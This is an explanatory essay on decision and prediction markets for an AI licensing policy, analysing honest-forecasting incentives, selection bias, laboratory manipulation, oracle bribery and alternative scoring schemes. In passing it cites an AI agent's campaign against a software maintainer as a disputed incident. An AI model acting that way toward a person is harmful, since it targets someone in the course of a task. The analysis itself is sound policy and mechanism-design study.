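Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that honest forecasting can always be a trader's best move only if every option, even the one that looks worst, has some chance of being adopted. The remedy is for the government to give every option such a chance and for the operator to divide each payment on an option by that chance.

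Suppose the government has a 99% chance of adopting the better-priced option and a 1% chance of adopting the other. The operator multiplies payments in the unlikely option's market by 100. If that option is no licence, a trader who corrects its price from 0.40 to 0.55 expects 0.01 × 100 × 0.0225 = 0.0225, the same as if the government were certain to reject the licence. The chance of each option cancels out, so she no longer cares which one wins. Correcting both prices earns her 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.0250 on average, while pushing the no-licence price to 0.61 earns 0.0189.

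Every option must have some chance of being chosen if traders are to strictly prefer honest forecasts. Suppose one option has no chance, and two traders disagree only about that option. Any given report earns them both the same on average, because the operator never scores forecasts about that option. No payment can therefore make each of them strictly prefer her own honest forecast.

Individual payments can be far larger than these averages. At $1 million per point, a trader who moves the no-licence price from 0.40 to 0.55 would normally win $157,500 if the count stays under 50 and lose $142,500 if it doesn't. With payments multiplied by 100, she wins $15.75 million or loses $14.25 million. She has to be able to cover that loss to make a trade worth $22,500 on average. The adjudicator's ruling on a doubtful incident now moves $30 million between this trader and the operator, up from $300,000.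 Multiplying payments to discourage dishonest forecasting therefore also makes it far more profitable to corrupt the adjudicator.

As the smallest chance shrinks towards zero, the operator's worst loss grows without limit. Chen and colleagues show how to calculate the minimum chance from a budget. If the final prices are 0.65 and 0.55 and the government can spend $10 million, it has to give the "no licence" option at least about a 1.6% chance, since $157,500 divided by 0.016 is roughly $10 million.

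*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) turns the remedy into contracts that people can buy. A no-licence contract would pay $100 if the government draws that option and the count stays low, with no refunds. A trader who buys 100 of them at 40 cents has a 0.55% chance of collecting $10,000 and otherwise loses her $40, so her average payout is $55. She can't lose more than she paid, which solves the problem of the $14.25 million. But the contracts are close to lottery tickets, and many people who know a lot about AI incidents won't want them.

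The hardest part is getting the government to act on the result of the draw. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to risk hiring the slower of two software developers, which they call "simply not credible behavior". A minister who drew the 1% ticket would have to tell the public that, because of a lottery, the country was going without a licence its own markets favoured. If traders expect her to draw again, the worse option no longer has any chance of being chosen, and they have no reason to bet honestly on it.

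Random choice is more believable when a bad draw does little harm. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes forecasts of which scientific findings would hold up in a repeat study. The organisers could repeat only a few studies, and traders might have tried to steer them towards the ones that would earn the traders the most. A simple rule would give every study a 5% chance of being repeated and multiply the payments by 20. An unlucky draw would waste one replication, while the effects of one on an AI licence could last for years.

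### Ways to avoid the lottery

The government could ask a single expert which option to choose and pay her based on the result. Suppose it promises her $100,000 if there are fewer than 50 incidents, whichever policy it adopts. She expects $65,000 with the licence and $55,000 without it, so she recommends the licence. Chen and colleagues show that this kind of payment works for a broad class of decision makers, without requiring them to choose at random.

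The government learns less this way. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that when reports drive the decision, an expert can be made to report truthfully only the expected value of the option she recommends. The government would learn that the licence offers a 65% chance, but it couldn't rely on her figure for no licence, so it wouldn't know whether the licence was worth its cost. It would also have only one person's knowledge, when the market was meant to combine the knowledge of many.

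Proxy forecasting still uses many forecasters. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose scoring forecasts against evidence that already exists instead of the eventual outcome. For example, the government could commission a confidential review of each option and ask traders to predict each review's conclusion. The government can score every forecast at once, including those about the policy it will reject, and simply choose the best option.

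In the simulations, the evidence is favourable two-thirds of the time if an option would succeed and one-third of the time if it would fail. A trader who thinks the licence has a 65% chance of success should therefore give a favourable review a probability of 0.65 × ⅔ + 0.35 × ⅓ = 55%. If the trader thinks refusing the licence has a 55% chance of success, the equivalent figure is about 52%. The options stay in the same order, and the government can calculate the original chances from these predictions. But the gaps between predictions are only a third as wide, so under a quadratic scoring rule a trader earns a ninth as much for a correction.

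If the government has no evidence of its own, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest recruiting an adviser, giving her a share of the benefits from a good decision, and using her report as the proxy. The government could also ask two people separately and reward them for agreeing, with a penalty based on earlier tasks to stop them from giving the same answer every time. The method requires each person's evidence to be independent, and it fails if the people supplying the proxy collude with each other or with the traders.

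The drawback for AI policy is that the reviewers take over the adjudicator's job. Traders would be paid for predicting the reviewers' opinion, so if the reviewers were known to underrate cyberattacks, traders would profit by forecasting as though cyberattacks hardly mattered. Wang and Pfeiffer assume that whoever holds the proxy reports it truthfully. Actual incidents might expose a false incident count, but the reviewers report before there are any incidents to check their opinion against.

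Some designs go further and pay people only according to one another's reports. *Carroll Mechanisms* concludes that truthfulness in these markets requires everyone to share the same prior beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen since. This is a strong assumption to make about people betting on the dangers of AI.

### What comes with a policy and what it causes

Even if every trader is honest, following the prices can lead to the wrong policy. Dynomight points out in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that conditional markets yield conditional probabilities. A contract on whether someone is charming might well be worth more conditional on that person reading Dynomight's blog, but this wouldn't show that the blog makes anyone charming.

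Suppose the licence raises the chance of staying under 50 incidents by ten percentage points, whether AI turns out to be tame or dangerous. The chance rises from 75% to 85% if AI is tame, and from 35% to 45% if it is dangerous. Traders think the two cases are equally likely, so the true chance is 65% with the licence and 55% without it, as before. But the government treats the prices only as advice, and ministers also see secret briefings from the laboratories. Traders expect them to adopt the licence in 80% of the dangerous cases and 20% of the tame ones.

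Adoption would then be bad news about AI. The licence contract is worth 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.85 = $0.53, and the no-licence contract 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.35 = $0.67. Every trader knows the licence would help and nobody has lied, yet the prices favour going without the licence by 14 cents.

Hanson calls this decision selection bias and says he has discussed it since 1999. In *Decision Selection Bias* he argues that it arises only when the decision uses information that the prices lack. He therefore proposes that the market make the decision directly, or that the people who decide be allowed to trade so that prices reflect what they know. He also says the moment of decision should be clear in advance. In his example, the bias leads a company to keep a chief executive it should dismiss, but he built the example as a worst case and thinks such reversals are rare.

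A dispute about two coins shows what his remedies can do. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Traders bet on each coin landing heads, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, and bets on the other are refunded. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment and revealed which way coin B lands a day before the close. Until then traders bid B far above A, and they were right to, because they would get their money back if B turned out to be the tails coin. Once they knew which way B lands, the prices were correct, so the final choice was too.

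Dynomight then described a version in which the bias can last until the close. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes immediately and a 1-in-30 chance that the organiser reveals whether coin B is the heads coin. Half the time the market closes first, and the organiser flips B because its price is higher. The other half of the time the reveal comes first, and the organiser flips B only if it is the heads coin. Overall, the organiser flips B in 79.5% of all cases and gets heads from it in 59% of all cases, so its contract is worth 0.59 ÷ 0.795 = 74 cents. The contract on A is worth 60 cents, so if the market closes before the reveal, the organiser flips the worse coin.

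Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that both sets of prices are badly biased and that it would be a mistake to act on them naively. In each case, information arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. He would prevent this by holding a new decision market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option. That works for coins, but a licensing law takes months to pass, and a laboratory could report an alarming test result at any time during those months. The government would therefore need a long series of markets, with enough traders in each.

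### Does it help if the market decides?

Rasmont, a critic of futarchy, argues that the bias survives even when the market alone makes the decision, because traders have hidden information. Suppose someone proposes a giant bronze bull in Times Square that would cost half a billion dollars and slightly reduce national welfare. If traders believe that such monuments win approval only when the economy is strong, they will take approval as a sign of a strong economy. Contracts on welfare with the bull will then be worth more than contracts on welfare without it, so the bull gets built. Conversely, a bailout can be rejected because approving it would suggest that a crisis is coming.

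Rasmont thinks these beliefs would sustain themselves. Someone who priced the bull contracts on the statue's own effect would lose money, because the bets stand only in good times, when welfare is high anyway. The convention also helps traders, because a person with good news about the economy can put all her money into the bull market instead of splitting it between two markets, one of which will only refund her. Rasmont accepts that the bias shrinks when everybody is well informed about the economy. It is worst when information is scattered, which is when a market ought to be most useful.

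A good reply is to look at the trader whose purchase tips the decision. Suppose everyone has the same information, the licence price has fallen to $0.53 because traders associate licences with danger, and the no-licence price is $0.55. A trader who buys licence contracts until the price reaches $0.56 knows that her purchase, and not some hidden danger, caused the adoption. She has therefore paid at most $0.56 for contracts worth $0.65. Other traders can see the same opportunity, so the superstition doesn't last.

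The reply is weaker when traders know different things. If some buyers of licence contracts might have seen a frightening test result, a rising licence price is again evidence of danger, and our trader can't be sure that her own purchase tipped the decision. So Rasmont seems right that the market can produce this bias by itself, but the argument doesn't show how large the bias would be. Rasmont's main practical evidence comes from markets at Ford in the mid-2000s on whether customers would like various car features if the company tested them. Traders overpriced some unpromising features, perhaps because they saw a decision to test a feature as a sign of its merit. Rasmont calls this evidence circumstantial.

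For AI policy, the original worry about ministers with secret briefings is probably the more serious one. Few governments would let a market alone make a decision like this, and the laboratories will usually know things that traders don't.

### Random decisions again

Making some decisions at random can help separate what a policy causes from what merely comes with it, but the result depends on how many decisions are random and which bets stand. Suppose the government decides 5% of cases by coin flip and lets all the bets stand. In the secret-briefings example, this cuts the false 14-point advantage of having no licence only to 12.8 points. The government would have to flip a coin in more than 58% of cases before the prices favoured the licence.

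Hanson prefers to randomise in one direction only, rejecting perhaps 5% of the proposals that would otherwise have passed. He reasons that skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. If no-licence bets stand after every rejection, random or not, this also changes very little, and their price falls only from 67 cents to 66. A commenter asked Hanson whether the bets would have to depend on the rejection being random, and in this example they would. If no-licence bets stand only after a random rejection, they concern the same mostly dangerous cases as the licence bets, so their price is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 43 cents. The licence price is still 53 cents, so the gap is the true ten points.

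The LessWrong post *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* describes an extreme version of this idea. (EDT is evidential decision theory, the view that people should judge an action by what it is evidence for.) The organiser cancels all bets 99.9% of the time, and the government can then use the prices however it likes. The remaining 0.1% of the time, the government picks an option at random and the bets stand. Since the bets count only when the choice was random, the prices should match the true 65% and 55%.

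Traders would be hard to attract, because a person who finds an error has only one chance in a thousand of being paid for it. The post suggests raising the sponsor's subsidy from $10,000 to $10 million. It predicts that companies would put up that money for about $10,010, since the sponsor would lose it only one time in a thousand. Commenters replied that money held in the market could earn interest elsewhere. Traders would have the same problem with their own stakes, unless someone sold them cheap collateral that was good only in the rare case when the bets stand.

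Rasmont objects that cancelling most bets also makes it cheap to buy a decision. Suppose a laboratory would gain $100 million from avoiding the licence, and officials follow the higher price 80% of the time. The organiser lets bets stand in 1% of cases, half with the licence and half without. If the laboratory buys up no-licence contracts, officials decide against the licence 0.99 × 0.8 = 79.2% of the time, but the laboratory can lose money on those contracts only 0.5% of the time. It could risk $15.8 billion and still break even on average.

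The post's answer to this kind of attack is that other traders would also make much bigger bets and would gladly take the laboratory's money. That is true on average, but they would have to raise billions of dollars for a 1-in-200 chance of collecting. Until somebody offers such financing, the laboratory has the advantage.

### Traders who can change the outcome

The laboratory in that example cares about the decision as well as its bets, and Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude such outside interests from their model. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers them, using the example of a mayor who must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and hiring a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier's compensation rule pays the forecaster enough to offset whatever she loses when an honest forecast leads the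 mayor to choose the park.

The mayor has to know how much the forecaster stands to lose. If the mayor knows only roughly, Boutilier's method can limit how far the forecast strays from the truth but can't guarantee honesty. A government using this method might have to pay a laboratory something like $100 million for an honest opinion about the laboratory's own regulation, and would have to take the laboratory's word for the figure. Boutilier's model also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the thing being forecast. That is reasonable for the weather, but a licence is meant to affect the number of incidents.

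A laboratory can also affect how many incidents occur. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models two players who can trade and then take actions that jointly determine the outcome, as a congressional staffer might bet on a vote and then help sway it. The paper sets aside large elections, where one person has little effect. AI incidents are closer to the two-player case, because a handful of companies build the most capable models.

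Earlier research on manipulation is reassuring only about trades that push a bet's price away from its correct value. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reviews work in which manipulators' trades left prices as accurate as before or improved them, because other traders profit by correcting the errors. Someone who changes the outcome makes her own bet correct, so other traders have no error to correct. The paper's own model concerns traders who move an asset's market price to win a bet on it. They take money from other bettors and make the asset's price less informative for everyone else. Similarly, a laboratory that caused incidents to win a bet would mislead regulators about how dangerous AI normally is.

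Refunds make this worse, because a laboratory can profit from a threat it never has to carry out. Suppose releasing a careless product would lower the chance of staying under 50 incidents by 15 percentage points. The laboratory bets against 10 million licence contracts, so if the government adopts the licence, the careless release is worth an average of 10 million × $0.15 = $1.5 million to it. If the release would cost less than that, traders should expect it to follow the licence's adoption, and the licence price falls from $0.65 to $0.50. The no-licence price is $0.55, so the government rejects the licence. The laboratory gets its stake back and doesn't need to release anything. The adjudicator never reviews the threat, because she rules only on bets that stand.

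In Shi and colleagues' (2009) model, as Chen and colleagues describe it, experts can act to change the future after making a forecast, and the right scoring rule rewards them only for changes the decision maker wants. A crude version of this rule for the licence would let laboratories bet on low incident counts but not on high ones. Laboratories would then make money by preventing incidents, but also by hiding them, which a real adjudicator, unlike a perfect one, might not notice.

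## Theory: what it costs to corrupt or delay a judge

A laboratory that would lose money from a true ruling may try to buy a false one. Whether that pays depends on how much the laboratory would gain from the false ruling and how much the judges would stand to lose by giving it. Liu and colleagues use this comparison to calculate how much money the judges should have at risk.

### The price of a false ruling

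Suppose people vote on what happened, with each vote weighted by the stake behind it. Let W be the total stake in one market, α the share of it that attackers need to decide the vote, and π the most they can gain from a false ruling. If attackers lose their stakes for backing a false answer, the attack costs them at least αW and earns them at most π. It can't be profitable if αW ≥ π, so the total stake should be at least π/α.

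If π is $7 million and α is 0.5, voters have to stake at least $14 million in total. About $7 million was the trading volume of a disputed Polymarket bet on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the US. Volume counts a contract again each time someone resells it, so Liu and colleagues measure the possible gain by open interest instead. UMA's threshold of 65% of the vote lowers the required stake to $10.8 million, because attackers have to risk a larger share of the total. But it also lets anyone with more than 35% of the stake block a true ruling.

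A stake large enough to protect one market may be too small to protect several at once. Suppose $2 million backs two markets, and a false ruling in either is worth $600,000. Attackers with half the stake would lose $1 million by corrupting one market, which is more than they would gain. If they corrupt both, they gain $1.2 million and still lose only $1 million. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each market's required stake among its voters in proportion to their votes. They let a group of markets go ahead only if no voter's total share across the group is more than she has staked.

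### Who decides that the voters were wrong?

Someone has to confiscate the stakes, but UMA can't take them from a corrupt majority because it treats the winning answer as correct. Liu and colleagues add a second tier of review. Traders get paid as soon as the vote is decided, but the stakes behind the winning answer stay locked for a set period, which is 48 hours in the paper's simulation. During that time, anyone can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the vote was wrong, the ruling stands, but the voters who backed the wrong answer lose their stakes, and the money compensates the traders who should have won.

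The proof that manipulation doesn't pay makes two strong assumptions, that someone appeals every manipulated ruling in time and that the reviewer is always right. If attackers think there is only an 80% chance of losing their stakes, the required total rises to π/(0.8α), or $17.5 million in the example. If voters have staked exactly $14 million, an attacker who can bribe the reviewer for less than $7 million would do better to pay the bribe than to risk the stakes. So a government can use the formula to set the voters' stakes only once it has found a reviewer who is hard to bribe.

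Liu and colleagues also assume that every question has one correct answer, which voters can find from public evidence at some cost. They exclude ambiguous questions, because it is unfair to confiscate a voter's stake when no answer is correct. This would exclude the dispute over the 49th and 50th incidents in the licensing market. Voters there could reasonably disagree about whether an AI agent's campaign against a software maintainer was serious, and the threat of confiscation would only make them guess the reviewer's opinion. The question in the GPT-7 contract is clearer, but it doesn't meet the assumption either, because the chat logs that would answer it aren't public.

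The scheme looks cheap for ordinary bets. Liu and colleagues used 3,029 Polymarket bets that people had challenged before June 2026, along with the actual stakes of UMA's voters, to simulate the reward needed to get enough voters to take part. The baseline case assumes that checking the evidence takes a voter about five minutes, at an average cost of $1. A reward of about $120 or less, shared among the voters, was then enough for 99% of the markets that could go ahead. That reward fell to about $20 if AI did most of the checking and rose to about $480 if a person needed twenty minutes.

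These results leave out 24 markets that needed more stake than all of UMA's voters had. Those markets are under 1% of the sample but include the ones where an attack would be most tempting. The rewards are also low because the questions are easy. In over half of UMA's recorded votes, the voters ruled that someone had proposed an answer too early. In the model, the reward rises in proportion to the cost of checking, so if each voter needed a week and $4,000 to find out whether an AI model had contributed to an attack, the $480 would become $480,000.

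### When the laboratory wants more than the market's money

Open interest is a sensible measure of π only if attackers want nothing more than to win bets. With a million licence contracts outstanding, a false ruling moves $1 million, and at α = 0.5 voters would have to stake $2 million to protect the market. But if a false ruling could also let a laboratory avoid the licence, and avoiding it were worth $100 million to the laboratory, voters would have to stake $200 million to judge the same $1 million of bets.

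Locking up $200 million for 48 hours would cost only about $44,000 in lost interest at 4% a year. Voters would worry more that the reviewer might rule against them wrongly. If they saw even a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing their whole stake this way, they would want another $200,000 to take part. Few people have $200 million to stake. Liu and colleagues suggest that when a market needs more stake than exists, the reviewer could rule on it directly. A single trusted reviewer would probably resolve the markets on important AI policies this way, without a vote.

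π is also hard to estimate. The government can look up open interest, but only the laboratory knows what the licence would cost it. Several laboratories might gain from the same false ruling, and they could share the cost of buying it.

A false ruling can be worth buying even after the government has chosen a policy, if the government will consult the same record when it reviews that policy. The laboratory may also benefit without buying a ruling if traders expect the judge to be biased.

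### A bias that traders expect

Suppose traders think there is a 30% chance that, without a licence, the judge will report fewer than 50 incidents regardless of the true number, perhaps because the laboratories would supply the figures. The other 70% of the time the judge is honest, and the chance of staying under 50 incidents is 55%, as before. The no-licence contract is then worth 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.55 = $0.685. The licence contract is still worth $0.65, so the government rejects the licence.

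The no-licence contract overtakes the licence contract once traders put the chance of this bias above about 22%. As with unclear wording, the bias would do no harm if traders expected it equally under both policies. But they would probably trust the count more under a licence, because it would bring inspectors with access to the laboratories' records.

An audit afterwards would probably find nothing wrong. The ruling is false only if the judge is biased and there are at least 50 incidents, which has a 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% chance of happening. Otherwise the ruling is true, even though the expected bias has already changed the policy.

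A trader who knows that the judge is honest might try to correct the price by selling the no-licence contract at 68.5 cents, knowing it is worth 55. But if she pushes its price below 65 cents, the government adopts the licence and she gets a refund, so she makes money only if the decision doesn't change.

### Delay

A laboratory can also lower a contract's price by making traders wait for their money. If traders expect a ruling after two years and could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the licence contract is worth 0.65 ÷ 1.04² = $0.601 today and the no-licence contract 0.55 ÷ 1.04² = $0.509. If they also expect the laboratory to spend a further five years in court contesting the incident count if there is a licence, the licence contract pays after seven years and is worth 0.65 ÷ 1.04⁷ = $0.494. That is less than the no-licence contract, so the government rejects the licence.

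As with the threat of a careless release, the laboratory only has to convince traders that it would go to court. If traders could earn 4% interest elsewhere, they would have to think the five-year dispute about 86% likely before the order of the prices changed. If they could earn 10%, a 41% chance would be enough.

Delay is easier to fix than bias. Paying interest on traders' held money would remove most of the distortion, though traders who need their money sooner would still dislike waiting. No similar adjustment works for a judge whom traders distrust, which is one reason people have tried to design markets that don't need a trusted judge.

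### Paying voters to agree

SchellingCoin, a design for a blockchain oracle, has many people vote on what happened and rewards those who vote with the majority. A voter who expects the others to tell the truth should tell it too. In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) describes a bribe that breaks this design and credits the idea for the attack to Andrew Miller.

Say each voter in the majority earns $100 and everyone else earns nothing. An attacker promises $101 to anyone who votes for the false answer, payable only if the true answer wins. The payments to one voter are then as follows:

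| | The others vote for the truth | The others vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| She votes for the truth | $100 | $0 |
| She votes for the false answer | $101 | $100 |

The attacker promises to compensate those who vote for the false answer if the attack fails. A voter therefore earns more by voting for the false answer whatever the others do, and she doesn't have to believe that the attack will work. If everyone reasons this way, the false answer wins and the attacker owes nothing.

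The usual fix is to require a deposit from each voter and confiscate the minority's deposits when the vote is close. Suppose 1,400 voters each deposit $10,000, for a total of $14 million. The attacker now has to promise $10,101 per false vote, but owes it only if the truth wins. In that case at most 699 people voted falsely, so the attacker needs about $7.1 million to make the promise credible. A laboratory with $100 million at stake could easily put up that much, and it would get the money back if the attack worked. The second-tier review in Liu and colleagues' design improves on this because bribed voters would lose their stakes even after winning the vote, so the attacker would actually have to pay them.

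Buterin considers two other repairs. The first is to let the next round of voting decide who deserved a reward in this one, so that an attacker would have to corrupt every later round too. But if an attacker actually pays to corrupt one distant round, voters in every earlier round have a reason to go along. The second is for voters to agree that 51% of them will vote for the truth and 49% for the false answer, so that the truth wins and the attacker has to pay. But each voter assigned to the truth would do better by switching, so the agreement would collapse.

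Real voters may be more honest than this. Buterin points out that Bitcoin's miners could be bribed in a similar way and that the system has survived, perhaps because enough people behave well that attackers aren't confident of success. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that even the simplest version of the voting game may be somewhat resistant. For instance, opponents of the attack could make the same promise to people who vote for the truth. Each voter would then want to be in the minority, because the losing voters would be owed money. That makes the attack costly, but it also makes the ruling depend on who has more money. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin 2015) concludes more generally that such systems can withstand attackers up to a certain size and fail against larger ones.

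The risk that a false ruling will make their tokens less valuable gives voters a reason to refuse bribes, but this reason weakens as the tokens are spread among more people. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) shows that bribing a majority of a blockchain's miners can cost much less than the miners would jointly lose. Each small miner barely affects whether the attack succeeds, and other people bear most of the damage.

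The same reasoning applies to token holders. Suppose 10,000 people each hold $1,400 of tokens, and a false ruling would halve the tokens' value, costing each person $700 and the group $7 million. If one person's vote changes the chance of a false ruling by only one percentage point, she expects a false vote to cost her $7. The attacker could therefore buy all 10,000 votes for a little over $70,000. Confiscating stakes avoids this problem because each person who votes falsely loses her own stake.

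### Judges who have placed bets

*Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) proposes a market in which a group of arbiters decides the outcome, though some of them may have bets in it. Each contract pays the fraction of arbiters who say the event happened. If six out of ten say there were fewer than 50 serious incidents, the contract pays 60 cents. With ten arbiters, no single vote can move the payment by more than 10 cents, which helps with borderline cases. But traders are then forecasting how the arbiters will vote, so a price of 65 cents could mean that they expect the arbiters to disagree about an event that is certain.

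The operator pairs each arbiter with another and pays them only if their answers match. Suppose the evidence points to either a low or a high count, and each arbiter thinks there is a 90% chance that her partner's evidence agrees with hers. The operator pays each of them k/2 for a match, where k is an amount it can choose. An honest report then earns 0.9 × k/2 = 0.45k on average and a false one earns 0.1 × k/2 = 0.05k, so lying costs 0.4k.

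If that arbiter holds 10,000 contracts and is one of ten arbiters, her vote changes the contracts' value by $1,000, so k has to be at least $2,500 to keep her honest. The general condition is k ≥ 2n/(mδ), where n is the number of contracts she holds, m is the number of arbiters and δ is the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For a vaguer question with probabilities of 60% and 40%, δ is 0.2 and k has to be at least $10,000. The most the operator could owe all ten arbiters then rises from $12,500 to $50,000. Appointing more arbiters doesn't reduce this total, because each vote would matter less but the operator would have more people to pay.

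Freeman and colleagues calculate that trading fees could cover these payments. If the question is perfectly clear and each person trades once, a fee below 5% is enough even when one arbiter accounts for 2% of the money at risk. They need to limit how much any arbiter can bet, and try to make large attacks impractical by assigning arbiters only after trading closes.

None of these payments is set with a laboratory that wants a particular policy in mind. The operator has made lying expensive enough that the arbiter won't do it for $1,000, but the laboratory can offer her $2,000. If traders expect it to bribe three of the ten arbiters in the no-licence market, the contract is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.55 = $0.685, the same as with the biased judge. Under majority rule, three bribed arbiters couldn't change the ruling on a clear question. So the fractional payment protects against one arbiter tipping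 the result, but gives a bribed minority more influence over the price.

The arbiters might also stop looking at the evidence. If they all say "fewer than 50" every time, their answers always match and they all get paid. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that this could pay them more than answering honestly. They suggest comparing arbiters' answers across many questions, which would work better for sports results than for a policy that a government adopts once.

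### Markets that settle themselves

A market could instead pay people according to what later traders think, without any ruling. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes that people forecast one after another, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of ending. When it ends, the last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else is paid for how much closer their forecast was to the final one than the forecast just before theirs.

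Suppose a trader moves the forecast for the licence from 0.60 to 0.65, and the final forecast is also 0.65. Her score is 0.65 × ln(0.65/0.60) + 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.40) = 0.0053, or $5,300 at $1 million per point. If the final forecast is 0.60, she loses about $5,400. To score an average of 100 people and give 20 more a flat fee, the operator would give the market a 1 in 120 chance of ending after each forecast.

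Without the flat fee, a trader could profit by misleading the person whose forecast decides her pay. The scoring rule rewards confident agreement more than cautious agreement, so she would gain by exaggerating if the next person believed her and then set the final forecast. With enough people in between, each adding something new, her exaggeration has little effect on the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Their design also avoids one problem with the arbiters' payments, because if everybody repeats the same forecast, nobody improves on the one before and they all earn nothing.

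This would be very useful for a decision market. The operator could pay for forecasts about both the rejected and the adopted policy, so it wouldn't need refunds or a lottery. It could also pay within weeks, so nobody would gain by threatening a long dispute. And it could ask forecasters directly what the licence would cause.

But the assumptions are demanding. Traders must be rational, indifferent to risk and start from the same beliefs, and must all know this about one another. Given the true answer, each trader's information must be independent of the others'. It must also be useful but not overwhelming. AI forecasters often read the same company announcements and test results. If those are misleading, the final forecaster will share the mistake, and the market will pay everyone who repeated it.

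Srinivasan and colleagues also assume that each person forecasts only once and cares only about her payment. But a laboratory could open many accounts. If it made 30% of the forecasts in the no-licence market, all putting the probability that the count would stay low close to 1, it would have about a 30% chance of making the final forecast. Honest traders would then do best by reporting about 0.68 instead of 0.55, because they are paid for predicting the final forecast.

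Nobody had tested the design on real forecasters when Srinivasan and colleagues published it, and they call such tests the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on which scientific findings would hold up when repeated. The repeat studies took so long that the researchers settled the market at its final prices. The market was right on 75% of the findings, but this isn't evidence for the design, because the traders had believed that the real results would decide their pay. If they had known that only the final price mattered, they would have been trading in what the review calls a bubble, with nothing outside the market to anchor the price.

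### Forecasters who predict one another

In reciprocal scoring, the operator recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two teams, and pays each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and report honestly, her best prediction of their median is her own best forecast of the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring*, so it has more evidence behind it than the self-resolving market.

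In one experiment, 1,284 people recruited online forecast things like oil prices and Covid-19 cases about four weeks ahead. Some competed for prizes under reciprocal scoring, which rewarded them for matching a panel of expert forecasters. On the main measure, they were as accurate as those competing on real outcomes, and both groups beat a group whose prizes were drawn at random. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on a second measure that covered the whole range of each forecast. The experts were themselves competing on real outcomes, so the experiment shows that people will work hard to predict an honest panel but doesn't test what happens when the panel's pay has no connection with the truth.

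A second study came closer to a policy decision. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters estimated how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Together they thought a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save over 40,000 lives in 2020.

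The two teams' agreement suggests that they made an effort, but it is much weaker evidence that they were accurate. The median forecast for total deaths was 280,000 in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, while the actual figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and about 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. Both teams were paid for agreeing with each other, so they could share an error of this size and still earn their bonuses. Nobody can check the estimates of lives saved in the same way, though Karger and colleagues found later research that supported some of the rankings and contradicted the high ranking of stay-at-home orders.

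Karger and colleagues say that the method is "not knave-proof". Forecasters can collude with a friend on the other team, do little work, or shift their answers towards what they think the others wrongly believe. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes given answers that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

Private information is a more serious problem for AI policy. A forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't will score better if she leaves it out of her forecast. Karger and colleagues answer that if each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that everyone misses it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That answer works for an obscure newspaper article, but if a laboratory has kept an alarming test result secret, the other team may have almost no chance of finding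 it, and an employee who knows about it would be paid to forecast as if she didn't.

Reciprocal scoring may be most useful for questions that no other market can handle. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes using it for long-range risks and for ways of reducing them. An operator could pay a forecaster this month for her estimate of the chance of human extinction, which an ordinary market can't do. The government would get a careful estimate of expert opinion, but would still have to decide how far to trust the experts.

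### Predicting a later panel

In *Why Normative Markets?* (2008), the law professor Michael Abramowicz proposes markets that forecast how someone picked at random from a highly educated group will evaluate a decision. Traders don't know who the evaluator is until later. If 65 of 100 possible evaluators would conclude in two years' time that the licence had been a good idea, a contract that pays $1 for approval is worth 65 cents. Abramowicz argues that this represents the whole group and makes decisions more consistent, because one evaluator's odd opinions hardly affect the price.

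Drawing the evaluator at random also makes bribery harder. If the government adopts any policy priced above 50 cents, a laboratory would have to win over 16 of the 100 possible evaluators to push the price below that. But this protection lasts only until the draw. If traders think there is a 30% chance that the laboratory will win over whoever is chosen, approval is worth 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5 cents, and the government rejects the licence. The operator would have to keep the evaluator's name secret until after the ruling.

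Hanson's *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* makes a different objection, aimed at Abramowicz's plan to have randomly chosen legislators judge past policies. (Predictocracy is Abramowicz's name for government by such markets.) Hanson argues that voters have mistaken beliefs about what policies do, and that legislators pander to those beliefs. Waiting a few years reveals some facts but leaves many of the mistaken beliefs in place, so traders would be paid to predict a biased verdict. Hanson prefers futarchy because it lets traders judge what policies do.

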